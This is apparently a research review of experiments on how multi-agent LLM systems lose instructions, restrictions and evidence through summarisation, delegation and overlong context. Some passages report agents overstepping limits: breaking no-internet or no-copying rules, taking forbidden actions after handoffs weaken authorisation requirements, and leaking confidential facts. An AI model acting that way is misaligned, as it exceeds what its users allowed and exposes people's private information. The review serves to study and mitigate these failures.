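In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and research records, then had several programs shorten the texts. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained. Instructions were kept more often when they were near the end or introduced as important, but using shorter texts made a bigger difference. In one set of agent records, the share kept reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the length grew to 100,000.

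Their remedy is a separate list of lasting instructions. A small model copies these from each user message, and the software attaches the list to every later summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, the share of answers that complied rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Like the promise list, this works by selecting what must last before the software discards anything. But the list contains only what the user says, so it would miss an instruction that reaches an agent as a tool result, such as a note from another agent in a shared file.

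### Good scores with missing rules

Losing instructions does not always lower an agent's score. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models. They varied how often the software summarised the context by setting the trigger between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex was worse at reproducing papers when summaries were frequent, scoring 0.38 with the trigger at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

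No alternative consistently beat an ordinary summary. Saving the complete history to a file, so the agent could look up anything the summary left out, did not improve results. Summaries written by a cheaper model worked for Claude Opus but lowered GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43.

The three rules for the program-building task appeared only in the user's first message. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but the summaries often left these rules out.

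| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary draws on the previous one, so there is no obvious way to recover a rule once it is lost. But part of the increase may come from differences in which models contribute to each average. At the lowest trigger, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 summaries per run and Claude Opus about five, so the averages for late summaries come mostly from the models that omit the most rules.

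Salle and colleagues argue that the scores held up because the agent's work was stored in files. An agent can reread its code to find out what it has built, but it can't learn from the code that the internet is off limits. They found a similar pattern in 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 lasting instructions. Summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

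Overall, those summaries kept 81% of the instructions, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. The real sessions used Claude Code, while Wang and colleagues relied mainly on smaller open models and inserted many of their instructions into text joined from separate conversations. Inserting instructions doesn't fully explain the gap, because their programs also kept at most 28.6% of instructions already in real programming records. The quality of the summarising model probably matters a great deal.

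It is less clear that agents then break the rules they have lost. In the program-building runs with no violations before the first summary, agents broke a missing rule before the next summary in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), compared with 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) for rules that the summary had kept. This difference could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus usually broke the rules before any summary had been written, so forgetting can't have caused those violations. The email experiment gives much stronger evidence of harm, but there the omitted instruction was the only thing stopping the agent from taking an obvious next step.

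The agent cannot tell from the summary alone that a rule is missing, and a partner may not notice either. If two agents start with the same instructions and only one has its context summarised, they can end up following different rules, with each assuming that the other still has the original ones.

### Separate notes for each role

Summaries can differ between agents. In the design by Yuen and colleagues, each agent keeps its own memory as notes in a fixed form suited to its role, with headings such as "current_position" and "proposed_solution". The developers write the forms by hand.

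On a set of planning puzzles, agents with these notes earned an average reward of 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the best other memory system and 0.023 with no memory. These results come from a single run with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the ranking could change in a second run.

In the other, more informative test, eight agents, including an infrastructure engineer and a machine-learning engineer, designed a system for processing data from self-driving cars. Over ten runs, another model scored the designs from 1 to 10. With the notes, the average score rose from 5 to 7 for scalability and from 3.6 to 4.9 for reliability. Documentation improved from 2 to 3.6 but remained poor, and Yuen and colleagues think the notes preserved the chosen components without the reasons for choosing them. The agents used about a third more tokens with the notes.

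The agents in the comparison group had no notes, only the recent conversation, so the test shows that notes help but not that separate notes are better than one shared set. It also didn't measure whether the agents' notes agreed with one another.

Each agent can see what its partners say in the conversation but not their notes. The group finishes when every agent has accepted the proposed design, and an agent can accept a design while its notes describe an earlier version.

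## Experiments in which evidence is divided among agents

When a lead agent divides documents among workers, two related facts may never appear together in any agent's context. Suppose one contract gives a company's revenue for 2025 as 40 million dollars and another gives it as 44 million. Each figure looks ordinary on its own, so two workers who read one contract each may leave the figures out of their reports, and the lead can't notice the conflict. This can happen even when every message is delivered and both workers' copies are up to date.

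### Conflicting figures in legal documents

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents miss such conflicts. It used 11 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In these tasks, agents review folders of company documents and report the problems they find. Zhang and colleagues chose numbers that appeared in several places and changed them in some folders but not others, creating 73 conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents received the ordinary instructions. A report passed if another model judged that it flagged the discrepancy and described the numbers accurately.

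The experiment compared three policies. With no delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents itself, create worker agents, or do both. With required delegation, the lead couldn't open the documents. It gave each worker a separate part of the collection and wrote the report from what the workers sent back.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 twice on every task under each policy, which gave 438 chances per policy to detect a conflict. Every policy had the same budget, and a system with money left over revised its report. Software recorded for each stage whether both conflicting figures had appeared.

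| | No delegation | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| Lead had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

With required delegation, the workers collectively read both figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of them (35.2%). The single agents had both figures in half of all cases but then flagged at most a third of those conflicts. An agent therefore needs both figures in one context to flag a conflict, but having them is usually not enough.

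Most of the pooled gain in reading came from Haiku, which found both figures in 21.2% of cases when working alone and 65.8% with required delegation. Its detection rate rose slightly, from 15.8% to 17.8%. The two GPT models already read widely on their own, and required delegation lowered each model's detection rate by 5.5 percentage points. Across all models, agents required to delegate found 58 conflicts and single agents found 71. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, especially as conflicts in the same task are not independent.

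All three models did best when delegation was optional, but only Haiku's result is clearly a success for delegation. Its detection rate nearly doubled to 30.1%. The GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model those workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases. The GPT lead agents read nearly all the relevant evidence themselves, so workers reporting both figures can't explain the improvement.

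### When two workers have one figure each

Zhang and colleagues then divided the 301 cases in which workers had read both figures into those where one worker had read both and those where different workers had read one each. They compared each case with the same model's result on the same conflict, in the same run, without delegation.

| | Cases | Workers reported both | Detected with required delegation | Detected by a single agent |
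|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both figures | 111 | 49.5% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 26.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |

The single agent did about equally well in both groups, so the conflicts in the second group were probably not much harder. The comparison also favours required delegation, because it includes only cases in which the workers had found both figures, while the single agent may have missed one. This makes delegation's poor result for divided figures more convincing and its good result for undivided figures less convincing.

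Some of the loss occurred after the reports reached the lead. When one contributor had sent both figures, the final report flagged 72.2% of the conflicts, but when the figures came from different contributors, it flagged only 17.1%. This contrast probably overstates how badly leads compare reports, because a contributor who sends both figures has often already noticed the conflict, and the lead only has to repeat the finding.

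Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' own behaviour determined which cases fell into each group. They suggest keeping the total evidence the same and varying only which agent receives which part. Required delegation also combines three changes: the lead must delegate, can't read the sources, and gives each worker a separate part. The experiment can't show which of these causes the harm. It also doesn't show that the lead ever had both figures at the same time, because the software counted a figure as available once it had appeared, even though compaction might have removed it later.

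The study also has smaller problems. Manual checks found that the judge had awarded three passes for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict. After the runs, Zhang and colleagues chose which stage of the work to grade for GPT-5.6 with required delegation. They tested only numerical conflicts in one type of legal task.

### Groups whose members each hold a clue

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, controlled which agents received each fact. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, uses a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. The facts given to every member of a group favour a wrong option, while facts given to only one member would reveal the right option if the group combined them. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

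In one task, four agents choose between West City (across a bridge), East Town (through a tunnel) and North Hill. All four know that the city has supplies, that the town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, the first two clues count against the bridge and the last two against the tunnel. North Hill is the correct choice because it still has a driveway.

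People also find such tasks difficult. In Li and colleagues' trial of three tasks, 12.5% of participants chose correctly before their group's discussion and 38.5% did afterwards, compared with 60.4% of participants who had all the facts from the start. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3% after discussion, compared with 73.3% when they had every fact. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everyone has than on facts only one member has.

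The full benchmark has 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve when given all the facts but seldom when given one agent's share. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best group, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%, but the same model scored 98.1% with all the facts.

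The weaker groups tended to agree on the option favoured by the shared facts before their members had mentioned the other clues. In tests with GPT-4.1 on three tasks, more discussion did not reliably help: accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though Li and colleagues tested the larger groups on only five tasks per size.

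These results show that agents can fail to pool what they know even when each has only a few sentences to read, but not how often this happens in practice. A hidden profile is designed so that the facts every agent has favor the wrong answer, whereas in ordinary work the shared facts will often favor the right one.

### Agents that know they hold only a part

Agents might do better if the task made it obvious that each had only part of the data. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that built Concord, tested this with 30 computing problems, such as sorting a list or finding its largest number. The data were divided among 2 to 100 agents, who could message one another or use shared files. Every agent had to submit the complete answer.

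For comparison, they also gave all the data to a single agent. The table shows the results for one of the three models, GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell gives the single agent's success rate, then the group's.

| Agents in the group | Combining one result from each agent | Passing results between neighbours | Reorganising all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7%, 82.0% | 90.0%, 62.0% | 80.0%, 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7%, 51.3% | 73.3%, 22.0% | 60.0%, 9.0% |
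| 50 | 33.3%, 18.0% | 30.0%, 6.0% | 26.7%, 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's task also became harder, but the single agent still outperformed the group. The size of the gap is uncertain because these figures average 61.7% for groups of two, while another table in the paper gives 34.4% for the same model. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 36.9% across all group tasks.

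Liu and colleagues' analysis of about 300 runs only partly supports their conclusion that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. The most common failure, in 37.2% of runs, was an agent submitting an answer before it had heard from enough others, so it had not yet collected the information it was supposed to combine. For example, one agent in a group of 100 contacted 28 others and then submitted 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9% of runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6% an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these failures.

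Yang and colleagues cite the early submissions as evidence of missing synchronisation barriers, which are points where software makes agents wait until the others are ready. Adding barriers is a reasonable remedy, since software can refuse an answer until every agent has reported. In these failures, the agents lack some of the data. Their information isn't stale, because the data in Silo-Bench never change while the agents work.

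Sharing files did not solve the problem either. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 31.5% with shared files and 40.4% when each message went to every agent. The other two models scored slightly higher with shared files. Giving every agent access to information doesn't ensure that they read it or know when they have read enough.

### Work that divides well

Dividing the work among agents can also help a great deal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks. The study covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with the same tools and similar computing budgets.

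On financial analysis, a lead agent with workers scored 63.1%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. One worker could study news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, with little need to consult one another. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object, while groups assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Across all six benchmarks, groups did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent.

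Kim and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance to agents losing information when they compress what they know into messages. Their statistical model provides little evidence for this explanation. Using only the AI model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, it predicted 36.0% of the variation in performance. Adding all their measures of coordination and the single agent's score raised this only to 37.3%.

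One of those measures, error amplification, estimates extra work from the agents' token use. It was 17.2-fold for agents that don't communicate, 7.8-fold for agents that debate without a lead, and 4.4-fold for agents under a lead. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and error amplification had no significant effect once the statistical model included the other measures.

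In the legal reviews, agents can easily divide the reading of documents, which is why Haiku found so many more pairs with workers. But to compare a figure in one folder with a figure in another, a single agent must have both.

### Facts that arrive without their restrictions

A worker's report can include the right fact but omit a condition on its use. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which agents had private information, such as a client's medical appointment, along with a restriction such as "for the scheduler only". Another agent then summarised the exchange for the next agent. A judging model scored each item from 0 if it was missing from the summary to 1 if it was preserved.

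With a limit of 25 words, facts needed for the task scored between 0.97 and 1.00 across three models, while restrictions scored between 0.56 and 0.69. Between 25% and 39% of the restrictions disappeared entirely. That limit is very tight. At 40 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.92 for restrictions, and the other two models scored 0.77 and 0.71. Plain summaries with no word limit scored about 0.80, so the limit does not cause all of the loss.

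Wang and colleagues then gave an agent the private fact, with the restriction worded in different ways, and asked it to write for an audience that should not learn the fact. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed it.

| Wording of the restriction | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
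| States that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A vague warning protects much less than even a polite request. The counts behind this comparison cover exact phrases and known alternatives. When a model also counted paraphrases, the totals rose, but they were still much lower with the request than with the vague warning.

The most effective remedy, attaching a list of permitted audiences to each fact, reduced leaks to zero for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. However, the experimenters supplied the correct lists, which a working system would have to extract from conversation. When 30% of the audience labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 15. When agents were only instructed to preserve restrictions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 58 of 288 cases and DeepSeek in 42.

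Rules about what an agent may do can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes handoffs that turned a missing authorisation into an optional check, or an expired exception into a precedent for continuing. Rewriting that obscured who was responsible for a decision stopped 76.7% of constraints from working and led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of cases. When the next agent received the original state directly, every constraint stayed in effect and no forbidden action followed.

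### A summary as a noisy channel

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, treat a model that writes summaries as a noisy channel, meaning a link that loses or distorts part of what passes through it. A compressor model turns a document $X$ into a summary $Z$, and a predictor model uses $Z$ to write an answer $Y$:

$$X \longrightarrow Z \longrightarrow Y.$$

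If the predictor sees only $Z$, it can't recover details of $X$ that $Z$ doesn't convey, however capable it is. The quantity that matters is the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the document. To estimate it, He and colleagues take several summaries of each of $N$ documents and give every summary $z$ of a document $x$ the score

$$s(z)=\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\bar p(z)}.$$

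Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes the summary $z$ from its source document $x$, and $\bar p(z)$ is the average probability of writing $z$ across all $N$ documents. The estimate is the average score of all the summaries. A vague summary that could describe any of the documents scores near zero.

The main practical finding is that a better compressor helps more than a better predictor. On questions about medical records, increasing the compressor from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by at most 12%. Larger compressors also wrote shorter summaries, so the computation they needed rose less than their size would suggest. This suggests that a developer who saves money by using a weak model for the workers may lose more accuracy than a strong lead can recover.

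The estimate measures something narrower than completeness, though. It can't exceed $\log N$, which a summary reaches if it fits its own document and none of the others. With 20 patient records, the maximum is about 4.3 bits, and a summary could reach it just by making the patient identifiable. A single four-digit figure can carry up to 13 bits, so a summary might reach the maximum while omitting the figure that conflicts with another document.

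He and colleagues also gave each compressor the question that the predictor had to answer. Even then, about a third of the compressors' faulty summaries contained no answer, another 30.4% left out necessary details, and the rest contained a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' workers had a harder task, because a worker summarising one folder might never have seen the document in another folder that determined whether a revenue figure mattered.

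*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that work one after another, each passing a note to the next. Some rules in the simulated worlds took several agents' lifetimes to discover. Agents left early observations out of their notes because they looked unimportant, so no later agent could connect them. The losses disappeared when one agent could learn the rule within its own lifetime. Longer notes and access to the original record helped, but rewording the request for a note did not.

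### Full records or condensed reports

These experiments bear on a disagreement among developers. Cognition, which makes programming agents, recommends sharing agents' full records, while Anthropic recommends condensed reports. The strongest evidence for full sharing comes from HiddenBench. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues had software add everything each agent knew to its opening message. In a separate test, an extra agent summarised the discussion after every round.

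| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary's summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short exchange of facts and doubts | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software reveals everything | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The secretary could summarise only what agents had already said, so its summary lacked any clue that nobody had mentioned. The gap in results between using the secretary and full disclosure therefore doesn't measure the harm done by summarising. The test shows that disclosure matters and that these models can use the clues once they have them.

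In the short exchange, each agent gave one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the best evidence and voted. This achieved much of the benefit without the agents revealing everything. The improvement may be smaller on other tasks, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly here. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% across the whole benchmark, and GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on the tasks with four agents.

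Sharing every fact also adds little text when each agent has about eight short ones. In a legal review, a lead agent given everything its ten workers read would have about as much to read as a single agent doing the whole review. The single agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment detected only 16.2% of the conflicts, so sharing everything would probably not have solved the problem.

Condensed reports can improve accuracy when the worker knows the question. On the medical records, GPT-4o was four percentage points more accurate with summaries from compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters than with the records themselves. On financial reports, it kept 97% of its accuracy with summaries from models of that size. However, these questions are about particular documents, so a good summary needs to retain only the information relevant to the question.

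Privacy is another reason not to share everything. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent with direct access to the full information and its restrictions leaked private facts in 20 of 48 cases with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. With a handoff that stated the restriction explicitly, leaks fell to 2 and 1 cases, respectively. A more capable model given the raw transcript leaked in only 1 of 48 cases, so the privacy risk of sharing everything may shrink as models improve.

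On this evidence, I would use condensed reports for questions that a worker can answer from its own documents, and give one agent direct access to the sources when the answer depends on comparing them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar recommendation, favouring overlapping assignments and a lead that can read the documents. Their results also suggest an option that would take less compute, in which workers could list every important figure with its date and source, including figures that look unremarkable, and software could compare the lists. Zhang and colleagues leave tests of such reporting formats to future work.

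## Experiments on context that is too long

The single agents in the legal reviews often had both conflicting figures but didn't flag the conflict. This could be called overload, a word that covers four separate problems. A model may miss a fact because of its position in the text. It may reason less well just because the text is long. Other text may mislead it. Reading everything also uses tokens and time, even when the answer is right. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. For example, repeating a deadline at the end of a prompt helps if the model missed it because of its position, but also makes the prompt slightly longer.

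### A fact in the middle

The best-known early result comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024). As *The Position Curse* (2026) summarises it, accuracy followed a U shape. Models found a fact more reliably when it was near the beginning or end of a long context than when it was in the middle.

The effect of position seems to have shrunk for simple lookups. *Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval tools, tested 18 models by hiding a sentence at 11 positions in long texts and asking about it. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

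Position still matters when the model has to solve a problem. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the legal reviews, placed a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long prompt. The rest of the prompt consisted of similar problems, either with or without worked solutions. The table shows accuracy on 50 problems per setting, with each older model above a newer one from the same company.

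| Model | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% | 90% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
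| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

Among solved problems, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle of the prompt as at the end, but among unsolved ones, all four still lost between 20 and 56 percentage points, even in an 8,000-token prompt. Comparing the older and newer models isn't entirely fair, because two of the older ones are "Flash" versions, which companies usually build to be small and cheap.

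The errors suggest that the models often solved the wrong problem. Across the five older models tested (the fifth was Qwen 2.5-7B), 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle of the prompt, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches must be coincidences, since a long prompt contains many answers, but the gap is wide. Repeating the problem at the end of the prompt brought every model to within four points of its usual score at 8,000 tokens. So the models could do the maths, and part of the apparent position effect is confusion with similar text nearby.

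Position effects also depend on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle of the context. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle. The paper attributes the better mid-context results to shallow cues such as overlapping words.

Agents' difficulty using text in the middle of a conversation does not justify cutting that text first. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that agents may still use such text, and that cutting it destroys any answer located there. An agent that overlooks a correction in message 30 might find it on a second reading, but only if the message is still in its context.

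### Length without distraction

To test whether length alone harms a model's performance, researchers have to lengthen a prompt without making the needed facts harder to find. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split ordinary test problems into the facts and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With the maximum amount of essay text as filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%.

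In one of their examples, the model had to find $x_3$ given $x_1=100$, $x_2=x_1$ and $x_3=x_2+46$. Without filler, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces as filler, it correctly wrote that $x_2$ equals 100, but then wrote that it didn't have the value of $x_2$.

Du and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the distraction:

- **Spaces instead of essays.** Llama still lost 48 points on adding three numbers from a list, and Mistral-7B lost 30 on school maths.
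- **Spaces before the facts.** The facts were then right next to the question, but losses still reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.
- **Masked filler.** The software prevented the model from using the filler at all, so that only the distance between the facts and the question differed from the short prompt. At 30,000 tokens, Llama lost between 19.6 and 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral between 7.9 and 34.

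These results are good evidence that distraction doesn't fully explain the drop in performance, but "length alone" slightly overstates them. Masking removes the filler but keeps the distance, while moving the facts removes the distance but keeps the spaces, so neither test isolates length. Masking itself may also lower scores, since on programming problems Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible spaces.

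Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions, and it added numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on maths. Du and colleagues didn't run the recitation test on these models, so the few losses could have come from missed facts.

One remedy is to have the model first recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only what it recited. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's maths score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Reciting also helped when there was no filler (from 70.6% to 76.2%), so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained at most four points on a standard test of long documents. The method depends on the first step, because any fact the model fails to recite is missing from the second prompt.

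### Text that looks relevant

An agent's context usually fills up with text about the same project rather than with spaces, and much of that text looks like the answer to a question about the project. Chroma calls such text a distractor. In its test, the question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. The four distractors included advice from a professor and advice from the classmate that the narrator used to think was the best, "but not anymore". The latter is close to a stale statement, although its wording makes clear that it is out of date.

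In Chroma's experiments, adding one distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Chroma presents most of these results as charts, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma doesn't explain why. If the result carries over to agents, they would have more trouble finding a fact in an orderly project history than in a shuffled one.

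A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. One question was how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. This comparison is useful to anyone building an assistant, but it can't show why the models did worse with the full history, because it changes the position of the relevant information, the length of the context and the amount of distracting text at once.

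Systems that retrieve memories instead of inserting the whole history have to choose how many to include. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Makes the Difference*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 between 0 and 100 retrieved pieces of earlier conversation. On one of their two datasets, a piece averaged 317 tokens, so 100 pieces came to about 32,000 tokens. As the number of pieces increased, answer accuracy generally rose and then fell.

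They also measured what share of the memories in its prompt GPT-4o used. If the prompt contains $m$ memories of a given kind and the reply reflects $n$ of them, the share is $n/m$. As they retrieved more memories, this share declined slightly for every kind, including memories that contained the answer.

A fall in the share of retrieved memories used is weak evidence of overload. If three memories contain the same address, a good reply needs only one of them. Search also puts the most useful memories first, so the later ones deserve less attention. The number of memories used is better evidence. It peaked somewhere between 5 and 50 retrieved memories and then fell, so the additional memories seem to have kept the model from using some that it would otherwise have used.

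To see which kinds of memory do harm, Wang and colleagues started with only the memories that contained the answer and added one other kind. Each figure below is the share of changed scores that improved, so 50% means no overall effect. The first figure in each cell is for LongMemEval and the second is for Long-MT-Bench+.

| Memories added | Reply contains the right answer | Reply respects the user's constraints |
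|---|---|---|
| Clarifying (shows whom or what the question is about) | 60%, 100% | 75%, 100% |
| Misleading | 42%, 50% | 39%, 33% |
| Irrelevant | 46%, 53% | 38%, 36% |

Misleading and irrelevant memories had little effect on whether GPT-4o found the answer, but they made it more likely to ignore what the user had asked for or ruled out. An agent given too much context might therefore give the right date despite being told not to share it. Some of these results are based on changes in very few replies, and a language model scored the replies.

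### What reading costs

Sreedhar and colleagues' scheduling experiment shows how the cost of reading everything grows. Compared with a prompt that contained only the conversation needed, keeping every reply took 1.5 times the tokens with two meetings and 10.5 times with 20. Those two numbers fit a simple formula. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt, such as the instructions and the calendar, is as long as one conversation. With $n$ conversations, the ratio is then

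$$\frac{1+n}{2},$$

which gives exactly 1.5 and 10.5. The fit may be a coincidence, but the formula shows why the cost of each decision keeps rising with the number of conversations even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

Full broadcast, in which every agent reads everything that every other agent writes, is more expensive still. Suppose $a$ agents each write a message of $m$ tokens in each of $R$ rounds, and each rereads the whole exchange before writing. The total they read is

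$$a^2m\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}.$$

With messages of 200 tokens and ten rounds, five agents read 225,000 tokens and twenty agents read 3.6 million. Four times as many agents read 16 times as much, because there are more readers and each has more to read. (This leaves out instructions and tool results.)

Sreedhar and colleagues counted tokens but didn't time the agents, so it is harder to estimate how much reading a long context delays an agent. The delay matters mainly because other agents can change things while that agent is reading.

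### More offers than an agent compares

Excess text often comes from other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language-model agents. A customer might want, for example, certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

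When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but this didn't improve its results.

The scoring makes these losses look larger than the underlying errors. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price, and one that misses any requirement is worth nothing. A customer who pays the average price $p$ gains $p$ from a suitable purchase and loses $p$ from an unsuitable one. If a share $f$ of purchases are suitable, the average benefit is $(2f-1)p$. If all purchases were suitable at first, $f$ would only have to drop to 67% for the average benefit to fall by 65.4%. One purchase in three would then be unsuitable, which is still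 a poor result for a shopping agent.

It is also unclear whether the length of the context caused the harm. In a separate test, agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two findings are connected. An agent with more results contacts more unsuitable businesses, which fills its context and also makes the first offer more likely to be bad. The second effect would do harm even if the model read long texts perfectly, because an agent that accepts the first offer decides before the later ones enter its context. Adding 97 blank or obviously irrelevant results to three good ones would help separate the two effects.

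The order of the search results had little effect on the stronger models. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third listing about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B chose the third listing 57% to 67% of the time.

In a later test by Sreedhar and colleagues, an agent with a private budget saw one line about each of 32 messages and chose which to read in full. It opened offers it couldn't afford as often as those it could, and applied the budget only when it replied. When it could read only a few messages, some of the ones it chose were offers it would have to refuse.

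They also tested the effect of other agents' messages more directly by adding 32 of them to the context of an agent answering a request. Accuracy fell from 93% to 77% for gpt-5.4-mini, while the larger models showed no comparable loss. In the simulations where a requester looks for partners, gpt-5.4-mini's errors caused the requester to miss nearly a third of suitable agents. Selecting eight of the messages recovered much of the loss and used less than half as many tokens.

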